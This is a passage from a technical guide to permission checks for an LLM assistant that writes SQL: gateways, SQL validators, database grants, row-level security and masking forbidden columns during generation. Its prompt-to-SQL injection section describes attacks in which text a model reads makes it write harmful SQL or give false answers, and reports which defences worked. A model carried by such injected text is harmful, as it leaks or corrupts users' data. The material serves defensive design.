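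The gateway also hides tools that a user could never call. A call to a visible tool may still be refused, because the gateway builds the tool list before it receives the call's arguments.

### Second paths and checks that fail open

A gateway protects only the traffic that passes through it. If the script that runs Maya's assistant also contains the database password, the model may be able to write code that connects directly to the database. The employer should keep the password in the gateway and configure the database to reject connections from anywhere else. Hiding a tool from the model isn't enough if the tool would still accept the model's calls.

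A second path can also exist inside the gateway. The Model Context Protocol lets a server offer prompts and readable resources alongside tools. AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* states that policies apply only to tools and that the gateway always allows prompts and resources. If Maya's employer published the salary list as a resource, the Cedar rules wouldn't protect it.

A check fails open if an error lets the action run. This can happen when the policy service times out and the application treats the missing answer as permission, or when a program returns a refusal in a format the application doesn't recognize. To fail closed, the application should start from "deny" and run the action only after receiving a valid "allow". Millstone and colleagues apply this rule to failures in identifying the agent, loading the policy and evaluating it. A call waiting for approval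 expires as a denial if none arrives.

If the check fails closed, the assistant depends on the policy service to work. Classmethod's *When an InternalServerException occurs after linking a Policy Engine* describes a gateway that returned an error because it lacked permission to use its newly attached policy engine. An outage like that pressures staff to turn the check off.

AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a setting that records the check's decisions without enforcing them. This is useful for trying out new rules, but if an administrator leaves the whole engine in this mode, the gateway logs denials and still lets every call through. The employer should regularly send a call that the policy forbids and confirm that the tool doesn't run.

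### Cached permissions

Surapani and colleagues estimate that a simple permission check takes microseconds, but that a full check of the task, the arguments and the chain of delegation could take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. An agent may make hundreds of calls in one session, so developers have a reason to save and reuse earlier decisions.

Suppose Maya moves to the south team at 10:00 and the application caches permissions for an hour. If it last looked them up at 9:50, she can still read north sales until 10:50. Long-running agents have the same problem, because a token may remain valid after the task ends or Maya cancels it.

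Keeping saved permissions for less time makes role changes take effect sooner but requires more lookups. The staff directory could instead notify the application when someone's role changes, so that the application deletes that person's saved permissions immediately. The application can also save decisions about routine reads but look up current permissions before it sends a message or commits a change. Even without a long-lived cache, policy updates may not apply instantly; in AgentCore, they take a few seconds.

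### Changes between decision and execution

An action can also change after it passes the check. Suppose the application approves `send_report("north-team@example.com", "north.xlsx")`, and another process then replaces the file with a salary list. The call now sends different data even though its arguments are the same. An application might also approve a SQL template and fill in the region afterwards.

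The simplest remedy is to run the same object that passed the check. The application fills in every value, prevents further changes to the action, checks it and then passes it to the database or tool. For `send_report`, it should also save copies of the recipient list and the file, because the contents of either could change while its name stays the same.

If different components make the decision and run the action, they need a way to confirm that they are handling the same thing. A cryptographic hash is a short value that a program computes from data and that changes if the data changes. The procedure could work as follows:

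1. The enforcement point computes a hash of the tool name, all the arguments, the recipients and the contents of any file.
2. After allowing the action, it signs a record containing the hash, Maya's user ID, an expiry time and a number for single use.
3. The component that runs the action verifies the signature, recomputes the hash and confirms the user and the expiry time.
4. It marks the number as used and runs the action.

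The expiry time prevents someone from using an old approval, and the number prevents anyone from using the same approval twice. Network failures complicate single use because the application may not know whether the action ran. In Vuppala's Biometric Update design, an employee confirms a request for access to a dashboard. If the reply gets lost, an identical retry returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. A request for another dashboard needs new confirmation.

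The hash can't show whether Maya has lost her permission since the decision, so Vuppala's design checks, just before granting access, that Emily is still eligible and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard. A database can do something similar for SQL by checking privileges when it runs the query, as long as the connection uses Maya's permissions and not the service account's.

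## Checking the tables, columns and operations in generated SQL

The Cedar rules for Maya's role depend on which tables and columns a query reads, but the model supplies only the query's text. A validator, a program that checks an action by fixed rules and gives the same answer each time, therefore has to parse the text and work out what each name refers to. It then lists the permissions the query needs and compares them with the policy.

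### Why searching the text isn't enough

A simpler check would refuse any query that contains the word `salary`. These two queries show why that fails:

```sql
SELECT * FROM employees;

SELECT emp_id, amount AS salary
FROM sales
WHERE region = 'north';
```

The check would allow the first query, which returns every salary, because the query doesn't contain the word. It would refuse the second because the model gave the amounts a misleading heading, even though the query reads only north sales, which Maya may see.

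The meaning of a word or symbol in SQL depends on its position, so a longer list of words to check for doesn't help. `DROP` can be a command that deletes a table, or it can be part of a customer's name inside quotation marks. A semicolon can end a statement or be part of a quoted value.

A parser uses SQL's grammar to turn a query into a parse tree, in which each part of the query has a type. In the first query's tree, the star is a request for all columns, which the validator can look up. In the second query's tree, `amount` is a column and `salary` is only its label.

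### Accepting one statement of a permitted type

Databases use different versions of SQL, so the validator has to parse each query in the dialect of the database that will run it. For example, `OPTION` is an ordinary name in PostgreSQL but begins a separate clause in Microsoft SQL Server (An, Mahathevan and Rigger, *Dialect-Agnostic SQL Parsing via LLM-Based Segmentation*, 2026). A validator set to the wrong dialect may reject a valid query or, worse, parse a query differently from the way the database does.

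Many validators use SQLGlot, an open-source parser that covers more than 30 dialects but can't parse every query. An and colleagues tested parsers on queries from the test suites of eight databases. In the hardest dialect, their own system parsed more than twice as many queries as SQLGlot. Test suites contain a lot of unusual syntax, so the gap should be smaller for ordinary business questions. Their system relies on a language model to split up text that its grammar can't parse. They leave for future work the uses where correctness is critical, and a permission check is one of them. A validator should refuse any query that the grammar can't parse, even though some of those refusals will be wrong.

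Next, the validator counts the statements, because if it inspected only the first of two, the database could run the second unchecked. *HarnessSQL* (2026) describes a system for training SQL agents. For SQLite databases, the system accepts a single read-only statement. It also opens the database in read-only mode and runs each query in a process that it can stop separately.

The statement must then be of a permitted type. *Bootstrapping Semantic Layer from Execution for Text-to-SQL* (2026) accepts only `SELECT` and `WITH` queries, so it refuses any type that its developers forgot or that a later version of the database adds. It also stops queries after 25 seconds and returns at most 10,000 rows. *AgentNLQ* (2026) instead blocks nine kinds of statement, including `INSERT`, `DELETE` and `DROP`, but its list leaves out `GRANT`, which changes permissions, and `CALL`, which runs a stored procedure.

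The validator has to examine the whole syntax tree because a statement's first word doesn't determine its type. In PostgreSQL, for example, a query that begins with `WITH` can contain an `UPDATE`, and `SELECT INTO` creates a table. SQLGlot keeps some statements it doesn't support as unparsed commands, which an allow-list that permits only `SELECT` queries will reject.

### Working out what each name refers to

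Suppose Maya asks which departments sold the most in the north, and the model writes this:

```sql
WITH north AS (
  SELECT * FROM sales
  WHERE region = 'north'
)
SELECT e.department, SUM(n.amount) AS total
FROM north AS n
JOIN employees AS e ON e.emp_id = n.emp_id
GROUP BY e.department
ORDER BY total DESC;
```

The part in brackets is a common table expression, or CTE, which gives a name to an intermediate result. The validator resolves the names with the help of the catalogue, the database's own record of its tables and columns:

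| In the query | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| `north`, `n` | the CTE, not a stored table |
| `*` | `sale_id`, `emp_id`, `region` and `amount` in `sales` |
| `n.amount` | `sales.amount`, through the CTE |
| `e.department` | `employees.department` |
| `total` | the calculated sum, not a stored column |

If a name isn't in the catalogue and the query doesn't define it, the validator rejects the query. The system described in *GROUND* (2026), which handles questions about dealers' repair orders, checks every table and column this way. It resolves CTE names first so that it doesn't treat them as missing tables. When a check fails, the system sends the model a list of the failures and asks it to correct the query or give up. It allows up to three revisions.

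A validator can't simply ignore every name that a CTE defines, because the same name can mean two things in one query:

```sql
WITH employees AS (
  SELECT emp_id, department FROM employees
)
SELECT department, COUNT(*)
FROM employees
GROUP BY department;
```

Inside the brackets, `employees` is the stored table, but in the last `FROM` it is the CTE. The validator has to resolve names separately in each part of the query, or it will miss the read of the stored table. It has to do the same for subqueries, since each can introduce its own tables and use columns from the query around it.

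The validator replaces each `*` with the columns it represents before checking permissions. `SELECT * FROM employees` then includes `salary`, so the validator rejects the query if the user isn't allowed to read that column. For a `*` inside a CTE, the validator checks every column, even when the rest of the query uses only one of them.

A view is a stored query that people can read like a table. The employer can have the validator look up the view's definition and check the user's permissions on the underlying columns, or treat the view as a resource with its own permissions. Suppose the payroll team wants analysts to use a view of average salaries by department. Checking the underlying columns would block analysts who lack access to `salary`, because the view's definition reads that column. Giving the view its own permission works better here, but somebody has to review the definition before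 granting access and again whenever it changes.

### The permission test

Fei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, state the comparison formally. Let Y be the generated query and Perm(Y) the set of triples (table, column, operation) that it uses. Let Π be the set of triples that the policy permits. The validator allows the query only if

Perm(Y) ⊆ Π

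This means that every triple the query uses must be in the policy, so one missing triple is enough for a refusal. Π should contain what remains after intersecting Maya's permissions with the assistant's, because the assistant can't write to the database. For her questions about sales, it is:

- `sales`: read `sale_id`, `emp_id`, `region` and `amount`
- `employees`: read `emp_id` and `department`

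These triples don't limit Maya to the rows for the north, so the application needs a separate check for that.

Fei and colleagues use a query that averages sales by department as their example. A version for Maya looks like this:

```sql
SELECT e.department, AVG(s.amount) AS avg_amount
FROM sales AS s
JOIN employees AS e ON e.emp_id = s.emp_id
WHERE s.region = 'north'
GROUP BY e.department;
```

| Triple in Perm(Y) | Where the query uses it | In Π? |
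|---|---|---|
| (`employees`, `department`, read) | output and grouping | yes |
| (`sales`, `amount`, read) | average | yes |
| (`sales`, `emp_id`, read) | join | yes |
| (`employees`, `emp_id`, read) | join | yes |
| (`sales`, `region`, read) | filter | yes |

The validator allows the query. The sales analyst in the original example may not read departments, so the same join would fail there.

Now suppose Maya asks for the north totals of well-paid colleagues:

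```sql
SELECT s.emp_id, SUM(s.amount) AS total
FROM sales AS s
JOIN employees AS e ON e.emp_id = s.emp_id
WHERE s.region = 'north' AND e.salary > 90000
GROUP BY s.emp_id;
```

The result contains only employee numbers and sales totals, but Perm(Y) includes (`employees`, `salary`, read), which isn't in Π. The refusal is correct because the result would reveal that everyone listed earns more than 90,000. Rerunning the query with other amounts would narrow down each person's salary, and sorting by salary would reveal who earns more than whom.

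The validator therefore has to collect columns from the whole query, not just the output. Fei and colleagues use SQLGlot to extract columns from joins, groupings, sort orders and filters as well. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana, 2026) also bans hidden columns from the whole query, but it allows some other columns only in certain positions.

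Read literally, the formula would let anyone count the rows of any table. `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM employees` names no column, so Perm(Y) is empty, and the empty set is a subset of every policy. A validator can prevent this by requiring permission to read at least one column of each table in the query, as PostgreSQL does.

Permitted columns can also reveal a forbidden one. In an example from Fei and colleagues, someone who is allowed to read hourly wages and hours worked, but not salaries, can estimate the salaries from the other two. Their test doesn't cover this kind of inference, so whoever writes the policy has to consider which columns are safe to allow together.

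### Running the checked form

After the query passes, the application should run the form that the validator checked. It can generate new SQL from the parse tree, with every `*` expanded into column names and every table name written in full. If an administrator then adds a sensitive column to `sales`, the expanded query won't read it. However, a bug in the SQL generator could change what the query means.

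*DRL* (2026) specifies a tree from which a program writes the SQL for each database. Its tests cover PostgreSQL and MySQL, but not yet the rules for SQL Server. *From Questions to Queries to Insights* (2026) describes a road-crash analysis system that takes a simpler precaution. The system checks each candidate query when the model writes it, then repeats the read-only check immediately before the query reaches the database.

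### Validators in use

Agrawal and Indukuri (2026), in *Schema-First Retrieval*, describe a system for companies with thousands of tables. It searches a catalogue for the tables and columns relevant to a question and gives the model only those. Its access gate has two parts. Before generation, it removes everything in the catalogue that the user may not view:

Candidates(u) = {o ∈ C | u ∈ ACL(o)}

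C is the catalogue, o is an object in it, such as a table or column, and ACL(o) is the list of users who may view o. After generation, the system parses the SQL with SQLGlot. If the query uses a table outside the user's grants, the system refuses it. Otherwise, the system adds any row conditions that the policy requires.

The second part is necessary because the model can still guess the name of a column it hasn't seen. Fei and colleagues tested this by hiding forbidden columns from several models. On a benchmark of 1,534 questions, a DeepSeek model used real but forbidden columns about 245 times per run, down from 495 when it could see the full list. For GPT-5-mini, hiding the columns raised the number from 69 to 144. Hiding columns shortens the prompt and may reduce violations, but it doesn't enforce permissions.

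Agrawal and Indukuri describe the final refusal as depending on which tables a query uses. Maya is allowed to read only part of `employees`, so her employer would also need the column test. Agrawal and Indukuri measured how well the system finds the right tables and columns and how often the resulting SQL runs, but not how well the gate blocks forbidden queries. They say the gate doesn't replace a security audit.

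HeimdaLLM is an open-source validator for SQL written by language models. Its *Safely executing LLM-generated SQL* explains that such tools can allow or deny particular tables, columns, joins and functions. They can also edit the parsed query, such as by adding a row limit or removing a forbidden column from the output. Adding a limit is usually harmless if the answer mentions it. Removing a column is riskier because Maya might not realise that part of her question went unanswered, and a salary filter elsewhere in the query would still reveal salaries.

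### Restricting the query while the model writes it

A system can also apply some of these rules during generation. *GRID* (Arjmandi, 2026) describes a company's system that runs a parser alongside the model. Before each token, the parser works out which tokens could continue a permitted query, and the system blocks the rest. If a role allows only `SELECT`, the model can't produce a `DELETE`, and it can use only table and column names from an approved list.

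Column permissions are harder to apply this way. In Maya's query, `e.department` comes before the `FROM` clause that defines `e`. Arjmandi argues that the kind of left-to-right filter GRID uses can't enforce permissions on individual columns, so GRID checks column permissions after parsing and sends violations back to the model to fix.

Miyamoto and colleagues enforce column permissions during generation, but only for a subset of SQL in which a column's position determines how the query uses it. Their system produced no violations within that subset with any of three open models on three benchmarks. A company could accept the narrower range of queries in return for fewer refusals. But the method needs control over the model's choice of tokens, which providers of closed models don't usually offer. A validator can work with any model because it checks the finished text.

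### Effects that the parse tree leaves out

The tree shows a function call's name and arguments, but not the tables the function reads. If Maya's database had a `team_bonus` function, the query `SELECT team_bonus('north')` would name no table, but the function might read every salary in the region. The policy therefore needs a list of permitted functions, such as `SUM` and `AVG`. Stored procedures can also hide the tables they read, but the allow-list already excludes the `CALL` statement that runs them.

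Reading a function's code doesn't always show which tables it uses. Some functions build SQL from their arguments and then run it, so the tables depend on values that exist only at run time. It is safest to leave these off the list of allowed functions.

Triggers are code that the database runs automatically when data changes. If the assistant were allowed to correct sales, the parse tree for an `UPDATE` would contain only the `sales` table, but a trigger might also recalculate somebody's bonus. An administrator therefore has to look up the triggers on a table before allowing writes to it.

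Views can widen access even when the database checks permissions itself. By default, PostgreSQL uses the view owner's permissions to check access to the underlying tables. If a payroll manager creates a view that includes salaries and gives Maya access to it, Maya can read the salaries. Newer versions of PostgreSQL can use the permissions of the person running the query instead, but the view's creator has to choose that option.

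The database may also interpret a query differently from the validator. Their SQL dialects may differ, or two tables in different parts of the database may share a name, so that a connection setting decides which one an unqualified `employees` refers to. Writing table names in full removes the ambiguity. The employer should also rerun the validator's tests after upgrading either the parser or the database.

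HeimdaLLM's documentation rates this kind of analysis as "theoretically complete", meaning it could in principle prevent every unsafe query. This is true only if the policy also excludes unreviewed functions and views, and if the two parsers agree. The documentation warns that SQL is complex and that parsers may contain undiscovered bugs.

### Grants and read-only roles

The database can enforce column permissions through grants, which are its own records of who may do what. In PostgreSQL, an administrator could write:

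```sql
GRANT SELECT ON sales TO north_analyst;
GRANT SELECT (emp_id, department)
  ON employees TO north_analyst;
```

PostgreSQL will then refuse a query from this role that displays salaries, filters on them or selects every column of `employees`. If the role already has permission to read the whole table, the second grant doesn't narrow that permission, so someone must revoke it first.

Grants have two advantages over a validator. The database checks them against its own parse of the query, so there is no second parser that might parse it differently. They also apply to every program that connects under a role with those grants, including a script that bypasses the validator.

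Grants protect salaries only if the query runs with Maya's permissions instead of the shared service account's. The application could connect as Maya, or keep a separate account for each role and choose one based on her session. Some databases also let a broad account switch to a narrower role after connecting. Separate accounts are safer, because switching roles is secure only if the generated SQL can't switch back.

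A read-only connection prevents unwanted changes but still allows unwanted reads. *SQL Query Engine* (2026) describes setting the connection to read-only as soon as it opens, so the database rejects an `INSERT` or `DROP` even if the model writes one. The paper calls this a hard boundary and more reliable than prompt instructions alone. An account without write permissions offers stronger protection, because a program can turn off the read-only setting on its connection.

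### Why a validator still helps

With the right grants in place, the database will stop the salary query. Fei and colleagues point out that this can leave the system safe but not useful. Maya gets an error instead of an answer, and the application can't determine from the error whether a permitted query could have answered her question. Some databases hide the forbidden values instead of returning an error, which makes the problem harder to notice.

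A validator can reject a query before the query uses a database connection, and can list every missing permission at once. If Maya asked for sales and salaries by department, the validator could report that she lacks permission only for `salary`, and the model could write a new query for sales by department.

A validator can also enforce rules that ordinary grants can't express. A grant gives Maya access to `departments` whatever she asks, but a validator can limit a question about sales to the `sales` table. Grants also don't control how a query combines the columns it may read, whereas *GROUND* allows only approved joins between tables. It also flags a query that should cover a particular period but has no date condition.

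Checking permissions in both the validator and the database also helps the employer find mistakes in its permission rules. If the validator allows a query that the database refuses for lack of permission, the two sets of rules differ, and an administrator should find out which is wrong.

### Prompt-to-SQL injection

In prompt-to-SQL injection, an attacker makes a model write harmful SQL through text that the model reads. Pedro and colleagues (2023), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, demonstrated such attacks on chatbots built with LangChain, a library for connecting models to data and tools. Of the seven models they tried, five were reliable enough for both of their chatbot designs, and nearly all of the attacks worked on those five.

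Those models are long out of date, but the comparison of defences is still useful. A read-only database role stopped four of the seven attacks. Rewriting queries to reach only the user's own records stopped two others. In the remaining attack, text stored in the database made the chatbot give a false answer, and only a second model that inspected query results caught it. Pedro and colleagues considered that model a partial defence because an attacker could deceive it too.

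Later work focuses more on the software around the model. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, argue that the model usually carries an attacker's influence to components that trust its output, rather than creating the weakness itself. A survey, *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), recommends running queries in read-only mode and validating the finished query. It also lists parameterised queries, but these don't help when the model writes the query itself.

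None of the checks on SQL would catch the false answer, because the query that retrieved the text was permitted. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) treats prompt injection as a problem of where data goes, and proposes keeping unsanitised data out of the prompt. If Maya's database stored customers' comments, the application would need to record which columns contain text from outside the company. It could then keep that text away from the model, or stop it from influencing a later call to `send_report`.

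## Limiting rows and the permitted uses of a column

The column test allows Maya to read `sales.amount`, but her permission covers only the rows for the north. Her employer might also want to let analysts see a department's average salary without showing them individual salaries. Rules like these depend on which rows a query reads and how it uses each column.

### Adding the user's restriction to the query

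An application can limit rows by adding a condition to the query before the database runs it. *Access Control in a Relational Data Base Management System by Query Modification* (Stonebraker and Wong, 1974) described this method for INGRES, an early relational database at Berkeley. In the paper's example, Smith may see only his own record but asks for Jones's salary. The system changes the condition `name = Jones` to `name = Jones AND name = Smith`. No row meets both conditions, so the result is empty.

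The administrator stores a set of rules for each user. Each rule lists some columns and may give a condition that the rows must meet. The system then handles each table reference in a query as follows:

1. It collects the columns that the query uses from that table, in the output or in a condition.
2. It finds the user's rules that cover all of those columns.
3. It replaces the query's condition, Q, with Q ∧ (Q₁ ∨ Q₂ ∨ … ∨ Qⱼ), where Q₁ to Qⱼ are the conditions in those rules.

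The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". The rules combine with "or" because each one permits some rows by itself. If Maya had one rule for the north and another for the east, she could read both regions.

A rule can also depend on which columns appear together. Another invented user, Jones, may see every salary as long as his query doesn't use names or departments. He may also see names and departments for everyone except Baker if the query leaves out salaries.

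Rewriting a query can remove rows the user is allowed to see. Jones can also see the names and salaries of employees who earn more than their managers. If he asks for those people, his query refers to the employee table twice, once for the employees and once for the managers. The system restricts both references to employees who earn more than their managers, so he gets only those whose managers also earn more than their own managers. A simpler query for names and salaries would give him the full list.

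### Putting the restriction on the table

It is tempting to add the restriction to the end of the query's text. Suppose the model writes this for Maya:

```sql
SELECT sale_id, amount
FROM sales
WHERE amount > 100 OR region = 'south'
```

If the application appends `AND region = 'north'`, the new condition applies only to the second half, because SQL evaluates `AND` before `OR`:

```sql
WHERE amount > 100
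   OR (region = 'south' AND region = 'north')
```

The part in brackets is never true, so the query returns every sale above 100 from every region. Putting brackets around the original condition would fix this query, but not one that contains a subquery or combines two `SELECT` statements with `UNION`, because a condition at the end restricts only one part of the query.

It is safer to replace the table itself:

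```sql
SELECT sale_id, amount
FROM (
  SELECT sale_id, emp_id, region, amount
  FROM sales
  WHERE region = 'north'
) AS sales
WHERE amount > 100 OR region = 'south';
```

The rest of the query can now use only the north's rows, whatever conditions it contains. The validator makes this replacement in the parse tree, after working out which names refer to the stored `sales` table.

Agrawal and Indukuri also edit the parse tree, but they add the condition to every `SELECT` that reads a protected table. This limits the rows correctly in ordinary joins but can change the result of an outer join, which keeps rows that have no match. Suppose Maya asks for every employee's north sales, including employees who sold nothing there. An outer join gives those employees an empty region, so a `region = 'north'` condition applied after the join removes them. Filtering `sales` before the join keeps them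 in the list.

### Row-level security in the database

Many databases can apply the restriction themselves through row-level security, a feature that limits which rows each user can see or change. *Access Control by Query Modification* (Byun, 2004) explains how Oracle's version works. When a query uses a protected table, the database calls a function that returns a condition for the current user, then adds that condition to the query before running it.

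In PostgreSQL, an administrator could write:

```sql
ALTER TABLE sales ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY north_only ON sales
  FOR SELECT TO north_analyst
  USING (region = 'north');
```

Once the first command has run, an ordinary role with no matching policy sees no rows. Like a grant, the policy applies to every program that connects under the `north_analyst` role. Policies can also cover writes. In Byun's Oracle example, users may insert rows that they own, but the database rejects a row with another user's name on it. A similar rule could stop Maya from moving a sale to the south while correcting its amount.

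PostgreSQL normally exempts a table's owner from its policies, so the assistant shouldn't connect as the account that owns the tables. The `FORCE` setting removes the owner's exemption, but superusers remain exempt. A 2026 talk proposal on Hasgeek, a conference site, combines this setting with grants and parse-tree validation to keep an agent within one customer's data.

If the assistant uses a shared account, the application also has to identify Maya to the database. It can store her ID or region in a session setting, which the policy reads. The generated SQL must not be able to change that setting, so the validator has to exclude any function that could change it. The application should also clear the setting before it reuses the connection for someone else. In Oracle, an administrator can allow only one trusted procedure to change such a setting, and that procedure can look up the user's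 details at login.

### PAR's assistant for restaurants

Mondal's *Multi-tenant LLM analytics with row-level security* describes an assistant that PAR Technology built on AWS for more than 300 restaurant businesses. In the first version, the model wrote SQL directly against PAR's data warehouse. The developers considered telling the model which business to filter by, but a model may omit the filter even after including it ten thousand times.

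In the current version, every request carries IDs for the brand group, the business and the person. A cryptographic signature reveals any change to them in transit. A model then checks whether the question matches a supported measure. If someone asks for "total sales", for example, the assistant asks whether they mean the amount or the number of sales.

Before any model writes SQL, the application uses the IDs to build CTEs that contain only the permitted rows. The model receives the column names and types of those CTEs and writes a `SELECT` for them. The application joins the two pieces. A version for Maya would look like this:

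```sql
-- written by the application
WITH my_sales AS (
  SELECT sale_id, emp_id, region, amount
  FROM sales
  WHERE region = 'north'
)
-- written by the model
SELECT emp_id, SUM(amount) AS total
FROM my_sales
GROUP BY emp_id;
```

A model can guess the names of hidden tables, and the real `sales` table is still in the database, so Maya's employer would need a validator that rejects every table except the supplied CTEs, or database permissions with the same effect. PAR Technology argues that even a manipulated model can't use tables it hasn't seen, because a query on an invented table name will fail, but this doesn't cover a guess that matches a real table.

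PAR also expects a query for another business's ID to fail with an access denial shown to the user. But in ordinary SQL, filtering for a value that isn't in the table returns no rows and no error. The application therefore needs another way to distinguish "no sales" from "no access", or the assistant may report that a competitor sold nothing.

### When a narrowed answer misleads

PAR gives the example of two people who ask, "What were total sales last week?" A franchise owner with two restaurants gets $84,000, and a brand manager with 200 gets $9.2 million. Both answers are right if each person is asking about their own restaurants.

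Now suppose Maya asks for the company's average sale. The `sales` table contains sales of 10 and 20 in the north and 60 in the south. The model writes a correct query:

```sql
SELECT AVG(amount) FROM sales;
```

The company average is 30, but row-level security filters out the south's sale, so the query returns 15. If the assistant replies that the average sale is 15, Maya may mistake this for the company average. If she asks which regions sold more than the north, the filtered query returns none, and she may conclude that the north sold the most.

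Stonebraker and Wong noticed this problem in 1974. When a user who can see only the toy department's salaries asks for the company average, their system can return the toy department's average or allow the true company average as a statistic. The administrator chooses which. If company averages are allowed, adding a condition that every employee meets still makes the system treat the query as restricted, so two logically identical queries give different answers.

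*Extending query rewriting techniques for fine-grained access control* (Rizvi, Mendelzon and colleagues, 2004) compares two models of access control. Under the Truman model, the database narrows each query to the data that the user may see, without telling the user. Under the non-Truman model, the database either runs the query unchanged or rejects it.

The administrator defines authorisation views, which are stored queries that describe the data each user may see. Maya's view would contain the north's sales. A query is valid if it could be rewritten to use only the views and still return the same result, whatever data the tables contain. A query for the north's average is therefore valid, but one for the company's average would be rejected because Maya's view doesn't include the south.

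Whether a query is allowed sometimes depends on the current data. In an example from Byun, a policy permits average grades only for courses with more than ten students, so a query about one course may be valid this year and invalid next year. Zhang and Mendelzon study a test for such cases in *Authorization Views and Conditional Query Containment*. The test requires the original query and its rewritten form to return the same results only on databases that look the same as the current one through the user's views. The decision therefore depends only on facts the user can already see, so a refusal reveals nothing about hidden rows.

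For an assistant, narrowing works well for questions such as "What did we sell this week?", provided that the answer includes the region. The application should add that label because it has a record of the restriction it applied, and the model may not. If the question is explicitly about the whole company, refusing is better than returning the north's average as the company's. The validator could also require the model to write `region = 'north'` in its query, so that the SQL and the answer describe the same data.

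### Testing a query with a solver

It is hard to prove that a query needs only permitted data, because very different SQL can produce the same result. *Blockaid* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2022) tries to prove this for queries from web applications. It intercepts each database query, blocks any that it cannot verify as complying with the policy, and lets the rest run unchanged. The policy consists of SQL views that take the user's ID as a parameter (Zhang, Panda and Shenker, 2023).

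Blockaid uses SMT solvers, which are programs that search for values satisfying a set of logical conditions or prove that no such values exist. For Maya's query, a solver can look for two databases that contain the same north sales but give different results:

| | North sales | South sales | North average | Company average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database A | 10, 20 | 60 | 15 | 30 |
| Database B | 10, 20 | 90 | 15 | 40 |

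Both databases look the same through Maya's view, but their company averages differ. A query for the company average would therefore reveal something about the south, and the application should refuse it. No such pair exists for the north average, so that query is safe. If the solver times out, the application should refuse the query.

Solvers can be slow, so Blockaid saves its decisions in a general form that it can apply to similar queries. Zhang and colleagues report modest overheads on existing web applications, where programmers wrote the queries in advance and the same forms of query recur. A model may write many different queries for the same request, so saved decisions might help less with Maya's assistant.

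### Four policies for using a column

Row restrictions don't help when Maya may use a column for one purpose but not another. If an administrator can only permit or forbid the whole `salary` column, analysts get either everyone's salary or no salary statistics at all. Miyamoto and colleagues instead give each column one of four policies and check how the query uses it:

| Column policy | Output, grouping or sorting | Join condition | Filter | Inside `COUNT`, `SUM` or `AVG` |
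|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| ConditionOnly | no | yes | yes | no |
| AggregateOnly | no | no | no | yes |
| Hidden | no | no | no | no |

The four column headings on the right are the possible roles. A query q is safe under a policy assignment P if

∀(c, ρ) ∈ cols(q): perm(P(c), ρ) = true

Here cols(q) is the set of columns in the query, each paired with its role ρ. P(c) is the policy for column c, and perm looks up in the table whether that policy permits the role. The whole query is unsafe if any use is forbidden.

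If Maya's employer changes `salary` from Hidden to AggregateOnly, Maya can ask for `AVG(salary)` by department, but she can't list salaries, sort by them or filter for people who earn more than 90,000. ConditionOnly would be a poor choice for salaries because it allows such filters. It suits a column that analysts need for joining tables, such as an employee number.

The benefit of having policies beyond Public and Hidden depends on how many columns need them. Miyamoto and colleagues added policies to Spider and BIRD, two standard sets of database questions, to make Spider-CU and BIRD-CU. In Spider-CU, the original query was permissible for 66.2% of the questions with all four policies, but for only 36.8% with just Public and Hidden. In BIRD-CU, the figures were 53.7% and 11.9%. A program assigned the policies from column names and past usage, so a company's own policies might produce a smaller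 or larger difference.

AggregateOnly doesn't guarantee privacy even within one query. The average salary of employee 17 is that employee's salary, and grouping by employee number gives one "average" per person. If employee numbers are Public, the table permits both queries. Stonebraker and Wong earlier gave the same example with an average over everyone named Smith. The employer would therefore also need a minimum group size.

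### Masking forbidden columns during generation

PCC-SQL, the generation-time system from Miyamoto and colleagues, enforces these policies by changing the scores that a model gives to each possible next token. Each time the model is about to write a column name, PCC-SQL takes these steps:

1. It works out the column's role from the SQL written so far.
2. It finds the columns in scope whose policies permit that role.
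3. It sets the scores of all other column names to minus infinity, so that the model can't choose them.
4. If no permitted column remains, it discards the query and returns a refusal.

Suppose Maya asks for everyone's salary and the model has written `SELECT department,`. PCC-SQL masks `salary` at this point because an AggregateOnly column can only appear inside an aggregate function. The model can still write `AVG(` and then `salary`, which produces a query for departmental averages. That query is permitted but doesn't answer her question, so the assistant needs to tell her about the change.

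The guarantee covers only a subset of SQL that excludes CTEs, `CASE` expressions, window functions and set operations such as `UNION`. About 92% of the reference queries in each benchmark fit within it. PCC-SQL leaked nothing within that subset, and its highest coverage on Spider-CU was 88.7%, with the 7-billion-parameter version of the Qwen coding model:

| Method, with Qwen 7B on Spider-CU | Leakage | Coverage | Execution accuracy |
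|---|---|---|---|
| Policies in the prompt only | 30.66% | 50.10% | 58.8% |
| Up to three retries after a violation | 0.39% | 50.19% | 59.1% |
| Same model checks its own SQL | 12.96% | 28.05% | 34.5% |
| IterGen, which backtracks after a forbidden name | 2.32% | 55.80% | 59.2% |
| PCC-SQL | 0.00% | 88.69% | 47.2% |

Leakage is the share of all questions for which the method returned SQL that broke the policy. Coverage is the share of all questions for which it returned SQL that complied and ran. Execution accuracy measures how often the generated query returned the same result as the original, counting only questions whose original query was permissible.

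The retry method's 0.39% leakage is about four of the 1,034 questions. Miyamoto and colleagues don't say what this method does when its last attempt fails, but it must have returned some violating queries, because leakage counts only returned queries. A validator that blocked them would reduce leakage to zero and leave coverage at 50.19%, since coverage never included them. Masking therefore isn't necessary for zero leakage, and its advantage over retries with a final check is higher coverage.

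Roughly three-quarters of PCC-SQL's advantage in coverage comes from substitute answers. For about a third of the questions, the original query broke the policy, and any permitted query that ran counted as a success. PCC-SQL produced such a query for 88% of those questions, compared with about 3% for the retry method. When the original query was permitted, the retry method returned the correct result more often, 59.1% of the time compared with 47.2% for PCC-SQL.

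With the larger Qwen 32B, PCC-SQL's execution accuracy was 48.2% on Spider-CU and 18.2% on BIRD-CU. Retries reached only 32.9% and 4.3%, because the model often refused permissible questions when the policies were in its prompt. IterGen scored higher than PCC-SQL on Spider-CU (62.4%) but lower on BIRD-CU (10.9%).

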